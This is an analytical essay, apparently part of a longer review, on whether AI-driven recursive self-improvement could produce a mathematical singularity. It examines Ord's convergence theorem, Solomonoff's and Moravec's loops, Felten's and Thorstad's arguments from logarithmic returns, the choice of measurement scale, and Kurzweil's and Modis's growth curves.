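A fixed delay also rules out a singularity in smooth equations. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which AI research improves software and the better software does more research. Their illustration uses an exponent of 1.39 and an initial growth rate that would double the quantity in four and a half months. In their smooth equation, the quantity then becomes infinite in under 17 months. They prove that adding any fixed delay, however short, before each improvement goes into use removes the singularity, and ability grows as a double exponential instead.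 The result supports Ord's point about delays but doesn't show how long they are in practice.

### The theorem and two early loops

Ord next lets the generation time change from one round to the next, and finds that a singularity requires exactly two things:

- The generation times must have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains must have an infinite sum, so that the quantity passes every finite level.

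Each condition is necessary, and the two together are enough. A surplus on one cannot make up for a deficit on the other.

A loop that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the work. Then AI researchers who run on the computers take over. Like Yudkowsky's engineers, they work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year, a quarter and so on, which adds up to four years. The gains have no finite sum, because each one is larger than the last, so the speed passes every finite level before the end of year 4.

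*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes a more gradual model. It assumes that the price of computing halves every four years while the research community is entirely human, and falls proportionally faster as machines enlarge that community. The date of the singularity then depends on how much people spend on machines. If a year's spending would buy, at starting prices, the equivalent of all human computer scientists, the singularity arrives after about 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold thus makes the wait less than five times as long, because cheaper computing soon makes up for the smaller budget.

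He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and expected a research community at least a hundred times as large as the human one within the 11 years. He was also open about the weakest assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. Until then, a series of new technologies (vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits) had made it cheaper, but for technologies not yet discovered he had "only [...] a faith based on performance of the past".

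The speed need not double every round. Suppose the first round takes two years and the machines' speed follows the square numbers, reaching 4 times the starting speed in the second round, 9 times in the third and 16 times in the fourth. The rounds then take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 3.3 years. If the speed rises only to 2, 3, 4 times the starting speed and so on, the rounds still get shorter, but their total length grows without limit. Moravec worked out that for the total to stay finite, the nth generation must be faster than the first by a factor of slightly more than n log n log log n and so on, with the same logarithmic factors that mark the border for f(A).

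*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models a world in which people add to knowledge at a steady rate and computers add to it in proportion to their total power. Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, since better algorithms and better circuits help each other. This assumption produces a singularity, but he thought it too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker assumptions. The model still produced a singularity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, as it would if both the number of computers and the power of each one rose in proportion to knowledge. When total computing power grew in proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential. Moravec's condition for a singularity is therefore much weaker than a doubling every round, but it still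 depends on a relation between knowledge and computing power that nobody had measured.

The theorem's sharp distinction does not always match what matters in practice. In one of a pair of cases given by Ord, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. Only the second case has a singularity, because only its generation times have a finite sum. But if A starts at 1 in both, then soon after year 2 it is a 620-digit number in the first case and about 3 in the second. In the second case A does go to infinity after about a hundred years, but with one year left it has gained only 461, so anyone living through the two cases would call the first one the explosion.

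### Floors and ceilings

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. Some loops in AI development can already run in seconds, such as a model rewriting its own scaffold, the software that feeds it tasks and tools. But improving the scaffold soon stops helping if the model stays the same. A better training method takes months to produce results, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these loops a good deal, but each probably has a minimum length.

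Such a floor removes the singularity from Solomonoff's loop and leaves exponential growth. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month and a half. The doublings take 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, as before, and A reaches 32 shortly before the end of year 4. Every later doubling also takes a month and a half, so A reaches 64 at the end of year 4, 16,384 at the end of year 5 and about 4.2 million at the end of year 6. A is then growing by a factor of 256 every year, whereas the human researchers at the start took two years to double it.

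This depends on each round multiplying the quantity by the same factor. If each round added the same amount instead, a floor on generation time would leave only linear growth. If the factor kept rising, as it does when the gain is A², growth would stay super-exponential even with a fixed generation time. Ord considers a constant factor quite plausible but doesn't argue for it at length, although his account of an explosion relies on it.

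In that picture, people do all the research at first, and the quantity grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential for a while. As the generation time approaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Finally, the quantity levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of a million, the loop above would flatten out before the end of its sixth year. From the second exponential phase onwards, the path is an S-curve, with most of the rise happening in about two years.

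Ord lists several things that could limit how far an intelligence explosion goes. Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible version that falls far short of what physics allows, and some skills may need training data that nobody has. Improvement may also stop early because of some weakness in the AI that began it. Two explosions could therefore end at quite different levels, which people overlook when they assume that any runaway must end near perfect intelligence.

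In an interview recorded in July 2026 (Wiblin 2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. The mathematics alone doesn't establish this, and he doesn't claim it does. The mathematics makes a literal singularity harder to reach, but hardly anyone expected one. Whether we get the kind of break in history that singularity claims are about depends on how low the floor is and how far the ceiling is above the start. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster and didn't change the shape of the curve, because the world would then go through a decade of progress every year.

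### What a finite record can show

The convergence test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but any record stops at a finite level. A loop could follow p = 1.1 for five years, until A reaches 1,000, and then grow exponentially, without a singularity. Another could follow p = 0.5 for 61 years to reach the same level, then switch to p = 2 and reach infinity in another 32 years. Data up to 1,000 would wrongly suggest a runaway in the first case and wrongly seem to rule it out in the second. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion.

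The same goes for rising growth rates, which look like the clearest warning sign. Suppose that some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. On the usual power-law model this would have to be a runaway to infinity, since there every super-exponential has a singularity. But if the rate went on rising by ten points a month, the quantity would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. The choice of measure makes this evidence weaker still, since growth that is super-exponential on one scale may be slower on another. (Taking logarithms does at least leave a true singularity on the same date.)

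These objections concern the far future of the curve, but detecting acceleration in the present also takes some effort. Li and colleagues imagine improvements that arrive one at a time, at random moments, and an observer who knows the initial rate of arrival. The observer wants to tell whether that rate is staying constant or rising by a known percentage with each improvement. If the rise is 1% and the observer accepts a 5% risk of error either way, the observer needs about 69 improvements by their formula. If the rise is 0.1%, the observer needs about 320. These figures assume that the observer sees every improvement and the exact time it arrives. Real observers see papers and product releases and don't know the rates in advance, so they will need more.

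Knowing that the loop is above the threshold would still leave the date uncertain. The wait is 1/((p − 1)g), so if p may be arbitrarily close to 1, very long waits remain too likely to ignore. Li and colleagues prove that, under a broad assumption about this uncertainty, the average wait is infinite even though an explosion is certain. In their model, even when every parameter is known, the uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to that time.

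The trend in A is thus a poor guide to its class, and a lawlike claim about the loop needs evidence besides the trend. Kendiukhov suggests watching for growth that bends upwards before machines take over the engineering entirely, assuming the change would be gradual. Such a bend would be some evidence, though a short one fits several functions. Ord would also ask how the response of progress to ability is changing, and how far developers can cut the generation time. One can study the last question directly, by finding out which steps in training and testing a model have to wait for something. Ord proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

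## Linear ability from exponential inputs, and the choice of scale

The equation dA/dt = kA^p describes a single quantity whose growth rate depends on its own size. Measurements usually involve both an input, such as computing power, and an ability that the input helps to produce. The best-documented argument against a runaway is that the input has grown exponentially for decades while ability has risen only linearly.

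### Chess and four other fields

Felten made this argument in January 2018, in his second post on the singularity for the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for several decades, and chess algorithms had also improved exponentially. Yet the best programs' Elo ratings had risen in an almost straight line for more than 30 years. (Elo ratings measure playing skill. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent can expect 64% of the points in a match, counting a draw as half a point.) Felten argued that if designing machines were like playing chess, exponential gains in a designer's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its design performance, and Good's explosion would not follow. He found this very plausible, and thought that anyone who expects an explosion has to explain why machine design should be different.

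Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found the same pattern in five fields. For each field, they collected records of how well computer systems performed and how much computing power those systems used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power accounts for |
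|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The evidence in the last two rows is weak. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and found only five models whose computing power they could work out. For oil, they dropped three of the four companies they had planned to study because the data were too sparse or looked wrong. They also removed a downward trend from BP's results, since companies drill the easy wells first. Some of the adjusted success rates are above 100%.

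The chess and weather results rest on longer records, with chess programs dating from 1957 to 2019. But algorithms improved over the same years as hardware, so the fitted effect of computing power includes the effect of anything else that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with far more computing power. Algorithms must therefore have contributed more than the remaining 12% suggests.

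Direct tests are better evidence because they are interventions, so they can support a lawlike relation and not just a trend, at least over the range that engineers have tried. The US weather agency checks whether a faster computer would help by letting a calculation that has to finish in one hour run for two. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team expected to gain 200 Elo points for every tenfold increase in speed, which is close to the 242 in the table.

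The pattern also has a known explanation in chess. If each player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead requires examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead requires a million. Each extra move multiplies the work by ten, so search depth grows only as the logarithm of computing power. In weather models, by contrast, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing power, so resolution grows as the cube root of computing power, which is much faster than a logarithm. The five fields may therefore have less in common than their straight lines suggest.

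The data don't establish that the relation is logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to a fixed exponent, here between 0.02 and 0.11. These fits were about as good as the logarithmic ones (somewhat worse for chess, better for Go). This is expected, since x^0.05 is close to 1 + 0.05 ln x unless x is enormous. For a tenfold increase the two formulas give 1.122 and 1.115, and even for a hundred-million-fold increase they give only 2.5 and 1.9. The difference matters in the long run, because if computing power grows exponentially, a logarithm gives linear growth in ability, while a power law gives exponential growth at a small fraction of computing power's rate.

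### What exponential ability would cost

Thorstad generalized from these findings, arguing that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth on almost any measure of performance. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years, which he expected many readers to find implausible. But if intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence needs super-exponential growth in hardware. He implied that hyperbolic growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow faster still.

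Suppose ability is the number of zeros in a computer's operations per second. Doubling ability then means squaring the speed. A machine with 10^10 operations per second has an ability of 10, and three doublings would take it to 10^80 operations per second, about the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Researchers have measured the relation between inputs and error more closely for language models. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss (roughly, how badly it predicts text) to the resources that went into it. The usual formula makes loss proportional to 1/N^α, where N is the size of the model, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) puts α between 0.05 and 0.10 in typical cases. Halving the loss therefore takes 1,024 times the resources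 when α is 0.10, and about a million times when it is 0.05.

These resource requirements are steep, but they follow a power law. If resources doubled every six months and α were 0.10, the loss would halve every five years for as long as the law held, which is slow but exponential improvement. Thorstad correctly notes in a footnote that scaling laws fall short even of a proportional return on inputs, but they don't show the linear pattern he describes elsewhere.

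Scaling laws also do not explain where the inputs come from. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) accepts that loss depends on computation in a stable way, but treats the computation in the formula as an abstract amount that engineers can supply more or less efficiently. According to the paper, further progress depends on both the exponent and how quickly people can keep doubling the efficiency of hardware, algorithms and systems. Nobody has found a trend for those doublings as clear as Moore's law. A feedback loop could arise here, because raising efficiency takes research, and AI systems might do some of it.

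### Points or odds

Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, which is odds of 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78, so a lead of 400 points multiplies them by ten. Felten gives the historical rate of progress as about 50 points a year, which multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33 every year. Linear growth in the rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds, at 33% a year, with a doubling every 2.4 years. The chess result in the table can be converted in the same way. The gain of 242 points from ten times the computing power quadruples the odds, so the odds rise roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. Returns still diminish, but much less sharply than "linear from exponential" implies.

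Some of Felten's readers made this objection, and he replied a few days later in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He called the exponentiated rating "ExpElo" and agreed that it makes exactly the same predictions as Elo, and that anyone can turn a linear measure of an improving quantity into an exponential one, or the reverse. He thought the important question was which measure best captures what we mean by intelligence at the task, and for chess he chose Elo. Chess officials had adopted Elo long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

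This is a reasonable argument that officials find equal steps of Elo convenient for sorting human players. It doesn't show that each step takes the same amount of intelligence, or that each would be equally useful to a machine that designs other machines. A commenter, Sami Liedes, objected that we can only order players from worse to better, so any numbers we attach to them are arbitrary. Felten granted that this is arguably right for chess, but thought that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognizing images. But error rates can be rescaled too. A fall from 2% to 1% can be measured as a gain of one percentage point or as a doubling of the average number of images between mistakes.

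Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that ability has no agreed units. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and some would measure it by how efficiently a system learns rather than by what it can do. Ord adds a less discussed problem: even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't determine whether the step from the third system to the second is larger than the step from the second to the first. Progress could be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another, and there might be no fact about which scale is correct.

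On the Elo scale even "doubling" has no fixed meaning. Officials could add 1,000 points to everyone's rating without changing a single prediction. A program that had gone from 1,000 to 2,000, and so had doubled its rating, would then have gone from 2,000 to 3,000, a rise of 50%. It is therefore hard to say what exponential growth in Elo would be, or why its absence should count against a runaway. (The same problem affects power laws fitted to Elo ratings, though not those fitted to forecast errors, because zero error has a definite meaning.)

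The same ambiguity appears in recent work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In *EdgeBench* (2026), agents' scores follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of working time. Around the middle of the curve, each doubling of working time adds a similar amount to the score, much as in chess. But the ratio y/(1 − y), where y is the share of the maximum score that an agent has reached, rises as a fixed power of time, so the S-curve disappears on this scale. Several other S-curves fitted almost equally well. *EdgeBench* therefore chooses among them by relying on a mechanism in which progress already made helps the agent find more, while the shrinking stock of unsolved work limits further gains. Agents that kept building on their earlier work did better than agents that spent the same budget on separate attempts, which supports this mechanism.

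In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason for measuring models by the length of task they can complete rather than by their accuracy on single steps. Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is then ln 0.5/ln p, which is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task the model can finish, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that length may be the better guide to economic value, since employers often pay people for their time.

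They tested this with a deliberately easy task. Each model received a list that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, it was given one word and had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, yet even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer, although their first-step scores had left almost no room for improvement. The experiment also showed that the formula is too simple, because models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The argument for measuring length is stronger than Felten's argument from convention because it is based on what the measure is for, but economic value is different from usefulness in building a better model.

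### The path back to the input

Suppose, as the sceptics do, that ability S is the natural logarithm of an input C, such as computing power. Then dS/dt = (dC/dt)/C, which means that ability rises at a speed equal to the relative growth rate of the input. If computing power grows at a steady 10% a year, S rises by 0.1 every year. Felten saw this pattern in chess.

In a feedback loop, greater ability may make the input grow faster rather than at a steady rate. The table shows five ways the growth rate of C could respond, with C given as a multiple of its starting value. In each case, S starts at 1 and C initially grows by 10% a year.

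| Growth rate of C | S in year 9 | C in year 9 | S in year 20 | C in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.4 |
| Proportional to √S | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4 | 20 |
| Proportional to S | 2.5 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 595 |
| Proportional to S² | 10 | 8,103 | no value | no value |
| Proportional to C | 3.3 | 10 | no value | no value |

In the third row, S grows exponentially and C grows as a double exponential. In the fourth, S follows dS/dt = 0.1S², which has a singularity at year 10. C is the exponential of S, so it becomes infinite at the same time. Replacing the square with any other power above 1 would also make both infinite in finite time.

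In every row, ability S is the logarithm of the input C. Plotting S against the logarithm of C, as Thompson and colleagues did with their data, would give the same straight line for all five worlds, including the two that reach infinity. A logarithmic output therefore can't rule out a runaway by itself, because the outcome depends on how ability affects the growth of the input.

Thorstad is right that exponential growth in S needs super-exponential growth in C, as the third row shows. This is a good argument against expecting exponential growth in ability simply because computing power has grown exponentially so far. It is weaker against someone who proposes a feedback loop, because the loop is supposed to speed up the input. Thorstad rightly asks such people to explain why more intelligence would bring proportionally more ability to design intelligent systems. *New report: Intelligence Explosion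 Microeconomics*, the post in which Yudkowsky announced his paper, names much the same thing as the key issue. He calls it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning what you get back when you spend computing power or better algorithms on the mental work of producing still better ones.

The five fields provide little evidence about this, because gains in ability there hardly increase the inputs. A stronger chess program doesn't make chips any cheaper. Engineers elsewhere supplied faster computers whether or not the programs improved, and owners of the larger systems spent more on them. The studies measured only how inputs turn into ability.

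Limits on the input are more serious when the output is logarithmic. In the third row, S reaches about 55 in year 40, and by then C has grown by a factor of more than 10^23. If the input can grow only a millionfold before it meets some physical or financial limit, S stops at about 15. Whether that is a low ceiling depends on what a unit of S can do. Thompson and colleagues estimate that a millionfold increase in computing power adds about 1,450 Elo points in chess, which would turn even odds into more than 4,000 to 1.

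Felten's own loop has a different return path. He supposed that intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm, dI/dt = k log I, which makes it grow roughly as T log T over time T. With k = 1 a year and a starting level of 2.7, intelligence reaches about 500 after 100 years and about 1,170 after 200. Linear growth would have taken it to about 1,000 by then, so this is barely faster than linear. Because growth is so slow, switching to the logarithm or the exponential of I would not produce a singularity.

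Felten's loop and the third row both contain a logarithm, but a unit of design skill adds a fixed amount to the input each year in Felten's loop and a fixed percentage in the third row. When the input is 1,100, its logarithm is about 7, so with k = 0.1 Felten's loop adds 0.7 a year and the third row adds 770. Felten defended the logarithm by appeal to complexity theory, which studies how much more computers can achieve with more resources. He did not explain why skill should add a fixed amount instead of a percentage, and his conclusion doesn't follow without that assumption.

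The first and most optimistic version of Moravec's 1999 model keeps the logarithm but has much stronger feedback. Knowledge is the logarithm of computer speed, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, as in the last row of the table. Knowledge stays well below speed throughout, at 3.3 one year before the singularity, but still goes to infinity. Felten and Moravec could agree completely about chess and still disagree about whether there will be an explosion.

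Money could also provide a return path. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Suppose that investors put a fixed share of this value back into resources, at constant prices. If value were merely exponential in S, say e^(bS), it would equal C^b, because S is the logarithm of C. The loop would then follow dC/dt = kC^b, which has a singularity for any b above 1. Super-exponential value would eventually outgrow C^b for every b, so the loop would have a singularity whatever the constants. Altman gave no measurements for his claim about value, and his company depends on the investment he recommends. But the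 claim does address the part of the loop that matters, how value depends on ability, and one could test it by measuring how revenue responds to each improvement in ability.

### When only the measure goes to infinity

Ord gives a general rule for which conclusions still hold when the scale changes. He calls two measures *similar* if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense, and so are Elo ratings and odds. Similar measures reach a singularity on the same date or not at all, so the convergence test gives the same result on either scale. But the claim that ability is growing super-exponentially may be true on one reasonable scale and false on another. In the second row of the table, for example, C grows super-exponentially while S grows only as the square of time.

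Some reasonable measures are not similar, however. Ord compares reliability with the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. Suppose that a system gets 90% of steps right and improves by one percentage point a year. On average it goes 10 steps between mistakes at the start, 20 in year 5, 100 in year 9 and infinitely many in year 10. This is exactly hyperbolic growth, with a growth exponent of 2. Fitting the usual equation to those numbers would give a singularity in year 10, but reliability has only risen in a straight line to 100%, without any feedback. The task length given by Sinha and colleagues' formula also goes to infinity as step accuracy approaches 100%.

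Ord compares this with a distinction in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one singularity at the event horizon and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon was a *coordinate singularity*, produced by the way the description measured position, while the one at the centre remained in other coordinates. A runaway in the mean time between failures is like the singularity at the horizon, because it results from the choice of scale.

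Chess is another case. Felten argued that programs would soon approach perfect play, which he put at a rating of about 3,600, based on research by the computer scientist Ken Regan. Suppose that a player makes a less than perfect move 1% of the time, and that each game takes 50 moves. The player then errs about once every two games, so it plays perfectly in about half of them. It draws those games against a perfect opponent and so scores at least 25% overall, which puts it no more than about 200 points below perfection. Felten pointed out that the ceiling exists on both the Elo and the ExpElo scale, which is true because the two are similar. But if we count the moves between errors instead, there is no ceiling, and a program that plays perfectly has an infinite score, even though it still can't do better than a draw against another perfect player.

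Narrow measures can mislead in the same way, because a system might get arbitrarily good in one domain while a broader measure that includes that domain stays finite. Ord thinks this could happen with the efficiency of computation. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, so even unlimited computing power might not make present systems good at tasks with no clear way to score the answers. He applies the same warning to time horizons, the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate. He also doubts that an infinite time horizon would drive a loop, because being able to work longer without a mistake need not make the next round of improvement any shorter.

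## Computing power as the variable

Computing power has the longest and cleanest record of the candidate variables, and Kurzweil, Vinge and Solomonoff all relied on it. Its growth is evidence of a feedback loop that might run away if computers drove it by helping to design better computers, but not if people drove it by putting in more and more work and money.

### Kurzweil's equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil models his law with two quantities that drive each other. V is computing power, in calculations per second for a fixed sum of money, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = c₂V). Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so the growth exponent is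 1 and both quantities grow exponentially.

Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. The second is much bolder. It assumes that the speed of discovery doubles whenever computing power doubles, and it leaves out human engineers.

Moravec derived the same exponential curve from nearly opposite assumptions. He supposed that a constant number of people, working without help from computers, add to knowledge at a steady rate, and that each addition multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. Speed then grows exponentially without any feedback. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore fits equally well whether or not there is feedback.

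Kurzweil's data showed computing power growing faster than exponentially. By his account, it doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century, and every year by 2005. To reproduce this, he added a variable N for the resources that people devote to computation and assumed that it also grows exponentially (N = c₃e^(c₄t)). Knowledge W then grows at a rate proportional to N times computing power V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. The relative growth rate of W rises exponentially, which makes W a double exponential.

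All the acceleration in this version comes from N, and N comes from outside the loop. Kurzweil does say that technology makes the economy grow, but he writes the resources as a fixed function of time, which nothing else in the model can speed up or slow down. If he had made them proportional to knowledge, the equation would have become dW/dt = kW², which reaches infinity at a finite date, a result he rejects. His milder one thus depends on an assumption about money that he doesn't defend. (For the logarithmic form that he also uses, dW/dt = W + W ln W, he gives the solution exp(e^t). That belongs to the equation without the first W, but the slip doesn't affect the shape of the curve.)

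### The curve and its dates

Kurzweil fitted his double exponential to the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on twentieth-century machines. His formula for this number is S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The table compares it with a plain exponential that has the same values in 1900 and 2000. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, his list of sources for the chart, includes an article in the magazine *BYTE*, a 1961 history of army computers and several chronologies from the web.

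| Year | Kurzweil's curve | Its doubling time | Plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years | 10^−5 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | 160 |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months | 10^9.4 |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months | 10^12.7 |
| 2049 | 10^26 | 8 months | 10^16.5 |

Kurzweil estimated that a functional simulation of one human brain takes 10^16 calculations per second. His curve implies that $1,000 would buy enough computing to simulate one brain around 2023 and all human brains, assuming ten billion people, around 2049. If growth were plainly exponential, those dates would be about 2046 and 2115, so the bend in his curve makes the second date 66 years earlier.

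Independent evidence supports a bend in the past. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites two studies that found super-exponential improvement in computers over long spans, and suggests that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less. It is less clear whether the bend continued. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in late 2022, does about 83 trillion calculations a second at standard 32-bit precision, or roughly 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, excluding the price of the rest of the computer. This is ten times above the plain exponential and about two hundred times below Kurzweil's curve. Counting the card's much less precise 4-bit operations instead puts it about twelve times below Kurzweil's curve.

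*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 as the date of the Singularity. He extrapolated hardware and spending on computation, and combined them with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. He needed more than the curve to get a date, because the curve is finite in every year. In the reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s, whereas the formula in the appendix reaches that level in 2026. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil treats the exponential trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. A perfect trend in hardware couldn't prove that, because the guess about disruption would still have to be right.

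### S-curves and their successors

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) builds on his objection that exponentials turn into S-curves and tries to estimate how much growth can remain. He thinks a process below about a tenth of its ceiling cannot seriously affect society, so if computing has already reached Kurzweil's "knee", it can grow by at most another factor of about 14.

The weak point in Modis's argument is the figure of a tenth. He supports it with the observation that tree seedlings are vulnerable to rabbits until they reach about a tenth of their full height, and with three historical cases in which he chose where to put the knee himself. It gave a poor forecast for Moore's law. He expected at most three more generations of chips after 2012, for less than an eightfold gain. His latest data point, Intel's Poulson processor, had 3.1 billion transistors. The 114-billion-transistor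 circuit of 2022 that Thorstad mentions has 37 times as many. Apple made it by joining two chips, but even one of them has 18 times as many as Poulson. Modis also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it later passed 90%.

Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's fits is stronger. Kurzweil judged an exponential fit to US economic output by its correlation with the data, which is high for almost any two rising curves. Modis used chi-squared, a measure of the distance between curve and data, and got 3,250 for the exponential and 1,112 for an S-curve, so by this measure the S-curve fits about three times better. But the better fit doesn't establish where the ceiling is, because an S-curve with a distant enough ceiling will always fit about as well as an exponential. The fitted ceilings are unreliable. Modis's fit to world population from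 1900 to 2009 stays below 10 billion people until 2100, while his fit to the data since the year 0 has a ceiling of 1,750 billion.

Kurzweil's broader claim about the pace of change allows a better test. For it, he drew on 28 turning points that Modis had compiled, from the Big Bang to the internet. If the series continues exponentially, the next turning points fall in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and by 2022 there is one every six days. On an S-curve, the next one comes in 2033. In 2012, Modis wrote that the 2009 turning point was overdue. He also admitted that his list was partly guesswork and that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which might by itself explain why the turning points cluster near the present.

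Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. Even a single technology may advance in steps. *Moores Law and Bigger Chips Again* (2021) describes the density of Intel's processors between 1959 and 2013 as a curve with two S-shaped stages, each with a characteristic time of 9.5 years.

Modis answers that a larger S-curve encloses any such series of small ones, and that it levels off too. In a finite world growth has to level off eventually, but that doesn't settle when. To estimate the date, he uses product lifetimes, which in his model are longest in the middle of the larger curve. Windows XP lasted longer than any other version of Windows, so he expects growth in Windows to end in the late 2020s, and he notes that this matches his estimate for the end of Moore's law. The match means little, because he had required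 his Moore's law curve to reach its ceiling by then.

A series of S-curves produces exponential growth only if each new technology has a much higher ceiling than the last and is ready by the time the last one levels off. The strength of Kurzweil's reply therefore depends on why past technologies arrived when they did.

### Chips, systems and markets

Chip makers adopted Moore's law as a target and planned around it, so its success is usually explained as a self-fulfilling prophecy. This explains why they tried to meet the target, but not why they were able to. Car makers couldn't have doubled fuel efficiency every two years by agreeing to do it.

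Chips are unusual because they consist of very many nearly identical parts. Shrinking each part to 71% of its length and width halves its area, so twice as many fit on the chip. For about thirty years, the power each transistor used also fell in proportion to its area. Robert Dennard and his team at IBM described this relation in 1974. Designers could therefore raise clock speeds from about 5 million cycles a second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. Then heat became a problem and clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 billion, so manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip.

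Faster chips help only if the rest of the computer and its programs can use them. If a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Engineers worked around this limit by giving the processors more data to process in parallel, which suits searching the web and training neural networks but not every task.

The market also had to grow, because the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and each generation of chips needed more sales than the last to pay for its factory. Better chips led to new uses and more sales, which paid for the next factory. This feedback loop runs mainly through customers and investors. Kurzweil's loop was also present, since engineers used computers to design chips, but nothing in the record separates its contribution from that of customers and investors. Demand also limits growth, because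 sales of any one product level off once everyone who wants it has it.

### Testing the regularity

Farmer and Lafond tested a generalized form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, at a rate that differs from one technology to another. They took cost records for 53 technologies, made forecasts from earlier dates without using the later data, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

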